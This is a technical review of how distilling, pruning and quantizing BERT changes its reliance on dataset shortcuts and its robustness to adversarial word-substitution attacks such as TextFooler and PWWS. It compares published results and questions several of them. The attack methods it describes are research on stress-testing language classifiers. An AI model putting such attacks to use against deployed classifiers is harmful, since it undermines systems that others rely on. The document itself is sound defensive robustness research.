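For three of the six-layer models, the published MNLI ratio differs slightly from the ratio calculated from the published accuracies. Rounding of the accuracies could explain the difference for MiniLM but not for the other two. The last column uses the recalculated MNLI ratio and the published ratios for the other tasks.

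| Model | MNLI ratio, published | MNLI ratio, recalculated | Average of three tasks, published | Average, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% sparsity | 1.204 | 1.204 | 1.101 | 1.101 |
| 60% sparsity | 1.266 | 1.266 | 1.132 | 1.132 |
| DistilBERT | 1.289 | 1.304 | 1.159 | 1.164 |
| MiniLM | 1.309 | 1.316 | 1.162 | 1.164 |
| Truncated, 6 layers | 1.247 | 1.247 | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| Pretrained, 6 layers | 1.229 | 1.243 | 1.130 | 1.134 |

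The corrections are small, and the pretrained model still has the lowest ratio of the six-layer models. A more serious flaw is that the ratio rises when a model improves on clean data and its accuracy on HANS stays the same. Conversely, when pruning increases sparsity from 60 to 70%, accuracy falls on both MNLI and HANS, but the ratio improves from 1.266 to 1.249 because accuracy falls more on MNLI.

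### Six-layer models made without distillation

Du and colleagues included two controls with the same 66 million parameters as the distilled models, to test whether those models rely on shortcuts because they are small or because of how they were compressed. One control keeps only the first six layers of BERT-base, and the other is a six-layer BERT pretrained from scratch without a teacher. Both have lower average ratios than DistilBERT and MiniLM, and Du and colleagues conclude that compression itself plays a significant role in the low robustness of distilled models.

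The differences are too small to support this. The truncated model's published average is 0.004 below DistilBERT's and 0.007 below MiniLM's. On HANS, the truncated model scores 51.6% and MiniLM 51.4%, so MiniLM's higher MNLI ratio, which makes it look more biased, comes almost entirely from its higher clean accuracy. If the truncated model had MiniLM's 83.1% on MNLI and its HANS score stayed the same, its ratio would be 1.308 instead of 1.247.

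The evidence for the pretrained model is stronger. Its published average is 0.03 lower than those of the distilled models, which corresponds to about two points of accuracy on HANS or FEVER-Symmetric. On HANS it leads by only 0.8 to 1.0 points, which is within the noise between runs. On the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, it leads DistilBERT by 2.8 and 2.2 points. BERT's scores on those versions had standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.1 points in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), so a lead this large over three runs is probably not just luck in fine-tuning. But DistilBERT does better than the pretrained model on both parts of PAWS. Each method is also represented by a single set of pretrained weights, so repeating the fine-tuning doesn't show how much another round of pretraining or distillation would change the result.

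Results from the four models suggest that BERT loses most of its advantage on HANS when it is cut to six layers, with or without a teacher. Distillation before fine-tuning doesn't prevent this loss, but there is little evidence that it increases it. In Xu and colleagues' test with TextFooler, by contrast, the truncated model was clearly the most fragile six-layer model, and distillation recovered part of the lost robustness.

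Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, made the same two comparisons on a larger scale. They distilled between different sizes of BERT, T5 and two families of image classifiers, using ordinary training and eight methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Students differed from their teachers by an average of 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 on out-of-distribution data. They differed on average from models of the same size trained without a teacher by only 1.4 points on ordinary data and 0.7 on out-of-distribution data.

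Cheng and colleagues conclude that models trained without a teacher are less biased, but their explanation of the figures is milder. They say distillation raised accuracy on ordinary data and left out-of-distribution accuracy almost unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. MiniLM's high ratio arises in the same way. A user who cares about the number of errors would have no reason to prefer the model with the smaller gap.

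Du and colleagues list the pruned model with 40% sparsity at 65.4 million parameters, almost exactly as many as DistilBERT. It scores 54.7% on HANS, against 51.2% for DistilBERT, and its average ratio is 1.101. If that count is right, parameter count can't explain why the six-layer models drop to around 50%, the score a model would get by following the shortcut.

The count may be too low, because it is 60% of all the parameters, and Du and colleagues pruned only the layers, leaving the embeddings intact. According to *A Win-win Deal*, the layers hold about 84 million of BERT-base's 110 million parameters. If the 40% refers to the layers alone, about 76 million parameters remain, and a model of DistilBERT's size would have a sparsity of roughly 52%. Its HANS score would lie between the 54.7% at 40% sparsity and the 52.8% at 60%. The pruned model would still score higher than all four six-layer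 models, but not by much. It also keeps all 12 layers and starts from the full pretrained BERT, so its advantage could come from depth or from better pretraining.

### Easy and hard items

Du and colleagues attribute the losses to shortcut learning. In their account, compressed models fit the items that a shortcut solves and neglect the rest. They test this on MNLI's own development data, using a split by Gururangan and colleagues, who trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The 5,488 items that this classifier got right are "easy", because the wording of the second sentence gives the answer away, and the other 4,302 are "hard".

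At 40% sparsity, the pruned model is right on 91.0% of the easy items and 74.9% of the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. The gap grows to 22.7 points at 85% sparsity. Compression therefore lowers accuracy more on the hard items, at least at high sparsity.

This is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it seems. Any general loss of ability would probably hurt accuracy more on hard items, because a model tends to be less sure of them already. Du and colleagues also left sparsities above 70% out of their main comparison because training became unstable and accuracy dropped even on ordinary data. The 22.7 points therefore come from a model that was failing in other ways too. A better test would check whether the pruned model's wrong answers on the hard items match the answers one would guess from the second sentence alone.

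HANS can test this because a model that falls back on word overlap should get worse on pairs where overlap misleads, but no worse on the others. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) reports this pattern in BERT models pruned with different random seeds. At 50% sparsity, the pruned models performed about as well as the full model on ordinary data but differed widely from one another on the misleading pairs. At 70%, they fell back on the shortcut and did slightly better than the full model on the pairs where it works. General damage would not have produced that improvement, so the shortcut explanation fits heavily pruned models well. Because the models differed so much at 50%, results from one pruned model are a poor guide to others with the same sparsity.

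### Softer targets for easy items

Du and colleagues propose lowering the teacher's confidence on items that a shortcut solves, because they think compressed models learn to be overconfident on those items. The method must first identify which training items are easy.

1. Prune BERT-base to five levels of sparsity between 20 and 85%, and record the loss $\ell_{i,t}$ of each training item $i$ at each level $t$.
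2. Compute the variance of the five losses. An item whose loss hardly changes as weights disappear counts as easy:

$$v_i=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\big(\ell_{i,t}-\bar\ell_i\big)^2$$

3. Rescale the variances to a difficulty $d_i$ between a chosen minimum $\alpha$ and 1:

$$d_i=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v_i-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

4. Soften the teacher's probabilities $p_{ij}$ for the labels $j$ according to the difficulty:

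$$s_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}^{\,d_i}}{\sum_k p_{ik}^{\,d_i}}$$

5. Train the compressed model mostly on the softened probabilities, with a small weight on the correct labels:

$$\mathcal{L}=0.1\,H\big(y_i,p_i^{\text{student}}\big)+0.9\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(s_i\,\|\,p_i^{\text{student}}\big)$$

Raising probabilities to the power $d_i$ is equivalent to using a temperature of $1/d_i$, so the method distills with a separate temperature for each item. On MNLI, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the easiest item has a temperature of 2, while the hardest keeps the teacher's original probabilities.

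To check the difficulty measure, Du and colleagues used it to sort the MNLI development items into easy and hard, and 82.8% of the items were classified as in the existing split. Calling every item easy would give 56% agreement. One weakness of the measure is that an item that all five models get wrong with the same loss has low variance, so it counts as easy.

The softening formula comes from confidence regularization, an earlier method introduced in *Mind the Trade-off* (2020). In that method, the exponent is $1-\beta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is the probability that a deliberately biased model gives to the correct label. Building the biased model requires knowing the shortcut in advance, for instance to supply word-overlap features. Du and colleagues use variance instead, which doesn't require that knowledge but does require training five pruned models first. They chose $\alpha$ by comparing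 easy and hard items in ordinary development data, and used the out-of-distribution sets only for the final test.

They compared the method with four simpler remedies. Ordinary distillation uses the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, and uniform softening applies an exponent of 0.9 to every item. Focal loss gives less weight to items the model is already sure of. Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary model and then gives more weight to the items that model got wrong.

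| Training | MiniLM: MNLI / HANS | 40% sparsity: MNLI / HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 83.1% / 51.4% | 84.0% / 54.7% |
| Ordinary distillation | 83.1% / 53.7% | 84.1% / 56.2% |
| Uniform softening | 82.7% / 53.8% | 84.2% / 56.5% |
| Focal loss | 83.2% / 55.6% | 84.0% / 56.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 82.8% / 55.7% | 83.8% / 56.3% |
| Difficulty-weighted distillation | 83.7% / 57.8% | 84.2% / 58.6% |

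Difficulty-weighted distillation raises MiniLM's HANS score from 51.4% to 57.8%, closing 6.4 points of its 8.4-point gap with BERT-base, and slightly improves clean accuracy. Ordinary distillation on the task accounts for 2.3 points of the HANS gain. The difficulty-weighted method beats the best simpler remedy by 2.1 points on MiniLM and 1.9 on the pruned model. Both differences are less than two standard errors by Zhou and colleagues' figure, but they are in the same direction.

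On FEVER-Symmetric, the method raises MiniLM from 53.4% and 60.7% to 58.0% and 63.3%, and raises the pruned model to 61.9% and 66.4%, above BERT-base. It makes little difference on PAWS, where MiniLM gains 0.2 points on the Wikipedia pairs and 2.4 on the question pairs, of which there are only 677.

Uniform and difficulty-weighted softening may soften by different amounts, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of treating items differently. The uniform version's exponent of 0.9 is a temperature of only 1.1. In the difficulty-weighted version, exponents on MNLI go down to 0.5, and because the largest variance sets the formula's scale, a few extreme items could leave most of the others near that minimum. Uniform softening with a lower exponent, such as 0.6, might have closed part of the gap.

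On MNLI, the repair raises MiniLM's accuracy on hard items from 73.2% to 74.9% and lowers it on easy ones from 90.9% to 90.6%. The gap shrinks from 17.7 to 15.7 points, as expected if the model relies less on the wording of the second sentence.

MiniLM's gain on HANS is better evidence about the effect of model size than any of the bias ratios. Changing only the fine-tuning, with the same architecture, parameter count and starting weights, recovers about three quarters of the loss. Six layers are enough to score close to BERT-base. However, Du and colleagues never trained BERT-base on the softened targets, so six layers may not be enough to match a full-size model trained that way. Full-size models can also gain from training against shortcuts. In *A Win-win Deal*, a different method of this kind raised BERT-large (24 layers) from 69.4% to 76.3% on HANS.

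## Searching BERT for sparse subnetworks that resist attack

The pruning methods discussed so far removed the weights or attention heads that seemed to matter least for ordinary accuracy. Two studies from 2022 considered robustness when choosing what to remove. In *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zheng, Bao and colleagues searched BERT-base for subnetworks that withstand word-substitution attacks. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues searched for subnetworks that rely less on shortcuts, and some of their results conflict with those of Du and colleagues.

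### Learning which weights to remove

An ordinary lottery ticket comes from iterative magnitude pruning. After the last cut, the surviving weights return to their pretrained values, and the researchers fine-tune them on the task. Zheng and colleagues kept this final step but chose the weights differently:

1. Fine-tune BERT-base on the task as usual.
2. Freeze the weights $\theta$ and train a mask $m$ over them for 20 epochs on adversarially altered inputs.
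3. Remove the weights with the lowest mask scores, all in one step. The same scores can give a subnetwork of any sparsity.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune them for three epochs on ordinary texts.

Nothing in step 4 is adversarial, so any extra robustness has to come from the choice of weights.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so in step 2 each entry is a random variable that can take any value from 0 to 1 but often lands exactly on one of the ends:

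$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta_i}\Big(\log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i}+\log\alpha_i\Big)\right),\qquad m_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s_i-0.1)\big)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\alpha_i$, and a larger $\alpha_i$ makes the weight more likely to be kept. The temperature $\beta_i$ sets how strongly $s_i$ is pushed towards 0 or 1. Values of $s_i$ below 0.083 give a mask of exactly 0, and values above 0.917 give a mask of exactly 1.

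The sparsity penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(m)=\frac{1}{|m|}\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_i-\beta_i\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

Each term is the probability that a mask entry is not zero, so $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected share of weights that remain. The full objective adds this penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1, to an adversarial loss:

$$\min_m\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\,m\odot\theta),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(m)$$

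The inner maximum is over small shifts $\delta$ in the vectors that represent the words of the text $x$. The procedure finds a harmful shift by taking a few steps of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_k+\eta\,\frac{g(\delta_k)}{\lVert g(\delta_k)\rVert}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\Pi$ pulls the shift back whenever it exceeds the limit $\epsilon$. In practice, Zheng and colleagues set no limit and took only two to five steps. They borrowed a cheaper way of using the gradients from FreeLB, a method that trains a full-size model against shifts of this kind. A shifted vector usually corresponds to no actual word, so the mask never trains on the synonym replacements that TextFooler makes in the final test.

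### Robustness at equal sparsity

Zheng and colleagues compared the robust tickets with ordinary lottery tickets of the same sparsity and with random subnetworks with the same share of each layer removed as in the robust tickets. They also tested FreeLB and InfoBERT, two defences for the full-size model. InfoBERT adds a penalty derived from information theory. IMDB is a set of long film reviews.

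| Model | IMDB, 20% sparsity: clean / after attack | AG News, 40%: clean / after attack | SST-2, 30%: clean / after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT-base | 94.1% / 12.2% | 94.7% / 14.9% | 92.0% / 5.0% |
| Ordinary ticket | 94.0% / 7.2% | 93.7% / 11.0% | 92.1% / 4.1% |
| Random subnetwork | 93.1% / 7.4% | 94.0% / 6.3% | 83.2% / 2.4% |
| FreeLB (full size) | 94.8% / 27.2% | 95.2% / 24.3% | 91.6% / 14.4% |
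| InfoBERT (full size) | 95.2% / 32.4% | 94.4% / 25.1% | 92.1% / 18.3% |
| Robust ticket | 93.8% / 55.6% | 94.9% / 28.5% | 90.9% / 26.7% |

On IMDB, the robust ticket kept twice as much accuracy under TextFooler as FreeLB and more than four times as much as ordinary BERT. On AG News, its advantage over FreeLB was only 4.2 points. With 1,000 attacked texts, the standard error of that difference is about two points for a single run, though each figure is an average over five runs. On MNLI, the robust ticket kept 18.4% accuracy, compared with 7.7% for full BERT. None of the distilled or head-pruned models that Xu and colleagues attacked on MNLI exceeded 9.1%.

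Both the adversarial loss and the learned mask are necessary for robustness. On IMDB, masks trained without the adversarial loss gave subnetworks with 5.4% accuracy under attack, lower than full BERT's. Replacing mask learning with magnitude pruning gave 15.1%.

The three subnetworks in each column have the same number of weights, the same pretrained starting values and the same final fine-tuning. Their accuracy under attack on IMDB still ranges from 7.2% to 55.6%, so the number of weights can't explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of size from the effect of training, because choosing the mask took 20 epochs of adversarial training. In *A Win-win Deal*, at sparsities below 50%, training only a mask over BERT's frozen pretrained weights worked about as well as fine-tuning the full model. Training a mask can therefore achieve much of what training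 the weights does.

Zheng and colleagues also built a full-size control by replacing BERT's pretrained weights outside the robust ticket with random values, then fine-tuning the whole network. On SST-2, its accuracy under attack was 15.7% after three epochs and 27.5% after ten, slightly above the robust ticket's 26.7%. On AG News it reached 21.8% and 24.6%. At least on these two tasks, much of the benefit seems to come from discarding certain pretrained values rather than from having fewer weights. The control did much worse on IMDB, with 13.4% and 18.6%, so the sparse structure seems to matter there. When they instead kept the ticket's structure but randomised its weights, accuracy under attack was at most 2.1% on all three datasets.

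There are also reasons to doubt how much these results reveal about compression:

- Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10 to 90% and reported the one at which the robust ticket was most robust. Picking the best of several noisy results could easily add a point or two, which matters for the narrow lead on AG News but not for the one on IMDB.
- The chosen sparsities are low. They count only the weights in the layers, so 20% sparsity removes about 15% of the whole model, and 40% removes 31%. As sparsity rises further, robustness falls until the robust ticket is no better than an ordinary one.
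- The zeros are scattered, so they save memory only if the software stores the surviving weights compactly. Kurtic, Hoefler and Alistarh (2023), in *How to Prune Your Language Model*, measured speedups from such zeros in DeepSparse, a program built for sparse models.

### Later tests of robust tickets

Two later papers repeated the comparison with FreeLB. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which is partly from the same group, fine-tuned the full-size models for ten epochs. *Towards Robust Pruning* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2023), from a separate group, tested the tickets at three fixed sparsities. Each table cell gives accuracy after a TextFooler attack for ordinary BERT, FreeLB and the robust ticket, in that order.

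| Test | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 12.2, 27.2, 55.6 | 14.9, 24.3, 28.5 | 5.0, 14.4, 26.7 |
| Xi and colleagues | 11.8, 35.0, 58.6 | 28.6, 34.8, 35.2 | 17.9, 29.4, 28.6 |
| *Towards Robust Pruning*, 30% sparsity | 7.4, 36.2, 55.7 | 19.1, 37.8, 33.4 | 12.7, 28.3, 28.9 |

The robust ticket's large advantage on IMDB appears in all three tests. On the other two datasets, it no longer clearly beats adversarial training of the full model, and on AG News it trails by 4.4 points in the most recent test.

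Longer training may be one reason. In Xi and colleagues' test, ordinary BERT kept 28.6% accuracy on AG News, matching the robust ticket in the original study, which trained ordinary BERT for only three epochs. The flooding experiments described earlier also suggested that ordinary fine-tuning was still improving robustness late in a ten-epoch run. Xi and colleagues' test and the original study may also differ in other ways.

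The robust tickets lose their advantage at higher sparsity. Li, Lei and colleagues found that the robust ticket scored 31.5% on IMDB at 50% sparsity, below FreeLB. At 87.5% sparsity, the robust tickets scored 6.5% on IMDB, 8.3% on AG News and 7.8% on SST-2, all below ordinary full-size BERT.

All the figures in the table come from TextFooler, but the tickets also resist other attacks. In the original study, the IMDB ticket kept 55.2% accuracy under BERT-Attack and 57.6% under TextBugger, which also misspells words, while full BERT kept 7.8% and 25.8%. Li, Lei and colleagues repeated both attacks on IMDB at 50% sparsity, and the ticket kept 43.1% and 46.1%.

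The ticket's three results on IMDB are oddly close, at 55.2%, 55.6% and 57.6%, although the attacks differ a lot in strength against full BERT, with or without a defence. The ticket may be robust to almost any small change in a long review, or overconfidence may disrupt all three attacks in the same way. A test with recalibrated probabilities, like Raina and colleagues', would help to distinguish between these explanations.

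### Removing whole heads and neurons

Xi and colleagues addressed two practical problems with robust tickets, the slow search and the scattered zeros. By their timings, finding and training a robust ticket took about 20 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Their own method removes whole attention heads and neurons, which makes the matrices smaller and speeds up the model on ordinary hardware. It multiplies the output of each head and neuron by a learned coefficient $c$ and trains the weights and coefficients together:

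$$\min_{\theta,c}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta,c)+\lambda_H\lVert c_H\rVert_1+\lambda_F\lVert c_F\rVert_1$$

The subscripts $H$ and $F$ stand for heads and neurons, and the penalties push unneeded coefficients towards zero. Xi and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the coefficients settles after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs, so they stopped the search then. They removed the heads and neurons with the smallest coefficients, reset the rest to their pretrained values and fine-tuned on ordinary texts. The whole procedure took slightly less time than fine-tuning full BERT.

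Pruning removed a sixth of the attention heads and 20 to 40% of the neurons. The resulting models kept 63.8% accuracy under TextFooler attacks on IMDB, 41.0% on AG News and 28.8% on SST-2.

Two models of about the same size and clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Xi and colleagues normally ranked heads and neurons across the whole model to decide which to remove, so some layers lost more than others. In a side experiment, they removed the same share from every layer instead. The total number removed was about the same, and clean accuracy on IMDB hardly changed (91.5% instead of 91.7%), but accuracy under attack fell from 63.8% to 1.2%.

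### Pruning without retraining

Li, Lei and colleagues argue that a pruned model's robustness depends on how much pretrained knowledge it keeps, and that retraining is unnecessary if the pruning does little damage. They first made a robust full-size model by fine-tuning BERT many times with different settings, some of them adversarial, and averaging the weights of the runs that improved accuracy under attack. They then pruned this model layer by layer, so that each layer's output changed as little as possible:

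$$\min_{\hat W}\;\lVert WX-\hat WX\rVert^2$$

Here $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $\hat W$ its sparse replacement and $X$ the layer's input for a few hundred sample sentences. The method removes one weight at a time from each row, choosing the weight $w_p$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{w_p^2}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}},\qquad H=XX^{\top}$$

and adjusts the remaining weights in the row to compensate. Magnitude pruning looks only at $w_p$, but this criterion also takes into account how well the other weights can make up for the loss. Before pruning each layer, the method recomputes $H$ and the layer's weights to correct for errors from the layers below.

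| Model | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged model, full size | 44.4% | 48.5% | 30.4% |
| Pruned without retraining, 50% sparsity | 53.2% | 48.5% | 43.1% |
| Pruned without retraining, 87.5% sparsity | 35.6% | 41.3% | 37.6% |
| Magnitude pruning with retraining, 50% sparsity | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

All four rows start from the same averaged model and show accuracy under TextFooler. At 87.5% sparsity, only about 11 million weights remain in the layers, yet the model is at least twice as robust as an ordinary full-size BERT on all three datasets. So the robust tickets' collapse at this sparsity is not an unavoidable result of having so few weights.

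Magnitude pruning with retraining removed nearly all of the averaged model's robustness. Xu and colleagues similarly found that a head-pruned model became less robust when they fine-tuned it again, but the effect here is far larger. The comparison doesn't show that retraining alone caused the loss, since the two methods also removed different weights.

The increase from 30.4% to 43.1% on SST-2 calls for some caution because pruning also lowered clean accuracy from 91.4% to 88.3% and involved no further training against attacks. The model may have become more robust, or the pruning may have distorted the probabilities that TextFooler relies on.

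### Subnetworks that rely less on shortcuts

The subnetworks in *A Win-win Deal* come from three settings:

- Prune a BERT that is already fine-tuned on the task.
- Choose a subnetwork, reset its weights to their pretrained values and fine-tune it, as with a lottery ticket.
- Choose a subnetwork of the pretrained BERT and use it directly, without changing any weight.

In each setting, Liu, Meng and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on shortcuts with a loss called product of experts. Like confidence regularization, it relies on a deliberately biased model that sees only the shortcut. For MNLI, this is a simple classifier whose inputs describe the word overlap between the two sentences. Training combines its probabilities $p_b$ with the main model's probabilities $p_m$:

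$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoE}}=-\,y\cdot\log\operatorname{softmax}\big(\log p_m+\log p_b\big)$$

Suppose the biased model assigns a pair with complete overlap 80% for "entailment" and 10% for each of the other two labels. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined probabilities are also 80%, 10% and 10%. When "entailment" is correct, the loss is already low, so the pair has little effect on the main model's training. When "neutral" is correct, the loss is high. Even if the main model gives "neutral" 80% and the other labels 10% each, the combined probability of "neutral" is only 47%. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the shortcut fails.

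Subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT kept at least 95% of its clean performance at up to 70% sparsity. This standard is fairly loose, because a model with 84% accuracy on MNLI could fall to about 80% and still meet it. On HANS and PAWS, the subnetworks did slightly better than full BERT even with the ordinary loss, and better still with product of experts.

The improvement with product of experts also appeared when Liu, Meng and colleagues trained only the mask and left the fine-tuned weights unchanged. A BERT model that relies on word overlap therefore already contains a subnetwork that relies on it less. The improvement did not come from sparsity, since full-size BERT trained with product of experts did at least as well as its subnetworks, which matched it at up to 70% sparsity.

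Adding HANS training pairs to the data used to choose the mask gave an estimate of how good a subnetwork could be. Subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT then scored nearly 100% on the HANS test pairs at 20 to 70% sparsity. This shows that sparse subnetworks have enough capacity for the task, but not that such robust subnetworks can be found without examples where the shortcut fails.

Performance dropped sharply at 90% sparsity, partly because of how the search worked. Starting the mask at 70% sparsity and gradually raising it to 90% improved MNLI accuracy from 72.1% to 76.8% with the same number of training epochs.

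### Whether pruning helps or harms

Du and colleagues found that pruning lowered scores on HANS and PAWS at every sparsity they tested, while *A Win-win Deal* reports small gains from pruning with the ordinary loss. *A Win-win Deal* acknowledges the disagreement in an appendix and notes that Du and colleagues studied only models with standard fine-tuning. This can't explain why results with the ordinary loss differ, and the appendix includes no test of the cause.

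Training length is the most plausible explanation. Du and colleagues trained every model, including the unpruned baseline, for five epochs. Liu, Meng and colleagues trained their unpruned MNLI model for only three, then continued training while pruning. Under their published algorithm, a magnitude-pruned model with 20% sparsity gets about one extra epoch, and one with 70% sparsity gets three and a half. Mask training adds as many as five epochs, in which only the mask changes. On QQP and FEVER, pruning can take as many as seven epochs on top of the baseline's three.

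Extra epochs can raise HANS scores without pruning. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tracked BERT's accuracy on MNLI during fine-tuning. Average accuracy stopped rising at around epoch 5, but accuracy on the rare examples that resemble HANS kept rising until around epoch 10. Pruning might therefore do some harm in both studies, with the extra training more than making up for it in one. Fine-tuning the full model for the same total epochs would test this.

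Disputes about pruning and clean accuracy have had a similar cause. The Sparsity May Cry benchmark seemed to show that every pruning method failed on harder tasks, sometimes at only 5% sparsity. Kurtic and colleagues traced much of the failure to a fixed schedule of three epochs and to pruning the word embeddings. With longer training, distillation and unpruned embeddings, even simple magnitude pruning worked at 80 to 90% sparsity. They did not test robustness.

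The choice of pruning method matters less here. In *A Win-win Deal*, mask training generally did better than magnitude pruning, but the small gains appeared with both, so pruning method alone can't explain the disagreement.

Both studies use accuracy on HANS, so the choice of metric can't explain their conflicting results there, but it affects the comparison on the PAWS question pairs. Du and colleagues measured accuracy on PAWS, while Liu, Meng and colleagues averaged each label's F1 score, weighted by how common the label is. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model finds. A model that calls every PAWS pair a paraphrase has an accuracy of 28.2% and a weighted F1 of 12.4%. If it then recognises a tenth of the non-paraphrases, accuracy rises by 7 points and weighted F1 by 14.

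A damaged model can also score higher on PAWS just by guessing more randomly. Liu, Meng and colleagues saw this at 70 to 90% sparsity, where PAWS scores rose while performance on ordinary data fell sharply. They advise against counting such gains as robustness.

Their rule for choosing the final version of a model may also have favoured robustness. For mask training on a fine-tuned BERT, they considered only versions from the last 30% of training, because they had seen earlier versions do well on ordinary data but worse on the out-of-distribution sets.

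## Whether 8-bit quantization makes BERT harder to attack

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, pruning and distillation left BERT's MNLI accuracy under the TextFooler attack within four points of the original model's. Post-training quantization raised it from 8.1% to 40.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%. TextFooler flipped about 90% of the original model's correct answers but only 50% of the quantized model's. On SST-2, quantization raised after-attack accuracy from 7.5% to 26.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 90.1%. If these gains are real, post-training quantization is a defence that takes very little compute, since it needs no training.

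| Model on MNLI | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.5% | 8.1% | 89.6 |
| Post-training quantization | 80.7% | 40.2% | 91.6 |
| Post-training quantization, then fine-tuning | 82.9% | 7.1% | 84.5 |
| Post-training quantization, then distillation | 84.1% | 7.5% | 86.1 |
| Quantization-aware training | 83.4% | 6.8% | 82.7 |
| Head pruning, distillation, then post-training quantization | 80.8% | 38.4% | 90.9 |
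| BERT-of-Theseus with distillation loss, then post-training quantization | 80.2% | 36.5% | 91.3 |

Quantization makes BERT more robust only when it is the last step. Distilling first and then quantizing kept accuracy under attack at 36 to 38%. Reversing the order restored nearly all the clean accuracy and gave the highest loyalty of any compressed model (94.0% for labels), but accuracy under attack fell back below the teacher's. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend pruning or replacing layers with a distillation loss, then applying post-training quantization where speed and robustness matter. Their Theseus model, compressed this way, runs 3.6 times as fast as the teacher.

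Low precision alone can't explain the robustness. Xu and colleagues list the same speedup for all four quantized models that keep the teacher's 12 layers and all its heads, so the versions with further training presumably also ran with 8-bit numbers. Those versions are as fragile as the teacher. The robust models differ from them in having rounding error that no later training has corrected.

### BERT and DistilBERT under three attacks

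Neshaei and colleagues took fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT models from Hugging Face and rounded them to 8 bits with the ONNX Runtime library, which computes the scale and zero point for the activations while the model runs. They used TextFooler, PWWS and the particle-swarm attack on 1,000 test items from SST-2 and from Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with emotions. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the adversarial examples before and after quantization.

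| Model and attack | SST-2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, TextFooler | 6.0% → 27.0% | 2.0% → 19.9% |
| BERT, particle swarm | 7.0% → 16.0% | 7.8% → 13.5% |
| BERT, PWWS | 12.0% → 55.7% | 6.9% → 29.3% |
| DistilBERT, TextFooler | 3.7% → 27.0% | 1.5% → 15.7% |
| DistilBERT, particle swarm | 7.0% → 16.5% | 5.7% → 9.7% |
| DistilBERT, PWWS | 14.2% → 45.5% | 5.4% → 27.3% |

Accuracy under attack rose in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 18.68 points. Clean accuracy fell by an average of only 0.1 points across six pairs of models, including two for MR, a set of short film reviews.

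BERT gained 20.0 points on average and DistilBERT 17.4. Neshaei and colleagues suggest that quantization may help larger models more, but about four fifths of this difference comes from one comparison, PWWS on SST-2.

One simple explanation would be that rounding makes the vectors of synonyms identical, so that swapping them has no effect. The file sizes speak against this. With every weight at 8 bits, BERT would shrink to about 25% of its original size, but it shrank to 41.5%. If the roughly 24 million embedding parameters stayed at 32 bits and the other 86 million went down to 8, the expected size is

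$$\frac{24\times4+86\times1}{110\times4}=41.4\%$$

The same calculation gives 52% for DistilBERT, and the reported figure is 51.8%. The word vectors themselves therefore probably kept full precision.

Neshaei and colleagues also compared quantization with adversarial training, for which they attacked 10% of the training data with TextFooler and added the resulting examples to the training set. Adversarial training raised BERT's after-attack accuracy from 2.0% to 5.3% on Emotion and from 5.3% to 18.7% on MR. Quantization raised it to 19.9% and 41.7%, on average 18.8 points higher than adversarial training did. Whether this comparison is fair depends on how the attacks worked.

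### Adversarial examples made for the original model

Neshaei and colleagues say they gave the original and quantized models the same adversarial examples, and the two examples they print are consistent with this. In one, an altered review ending in "refreshfully novel twit" fools BERT, but the quantized BERT classifies it correctly. They don't explicitly state that the search never queried the quantized models, but the most natural reading is that they found the examples by attacking the original models and then reused them on the quantized ones.

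If so, the quantized models would almost certainly have looked better. This is an inference from how the attack works, not a measured result. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, and it chooses among successful replacements by similarity in meaning, not by how confident the model is in the wrong label. Many of the resulting texts will therefore lie just past the original model's decision boundary, where a small shift in the scores restores the correct answer.

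In the invented film review used earlier, the successful replacement lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.44. Suppose rounding shifts the difference between the two scores by 0.3. If the shift favours "positive", the probability for the altered review rises from 0.44 to 0.51 and the model is right again. The same shift in the other direction would only lower the probability for the unaltered review from 0.91 to 0.88. Rounding can leave clean accuracy almost intact and still make many adversarial examples fail. Shifts in the wrong direction can't reduce accuracy on the successful examples, because the original model already gets all of those wrong.

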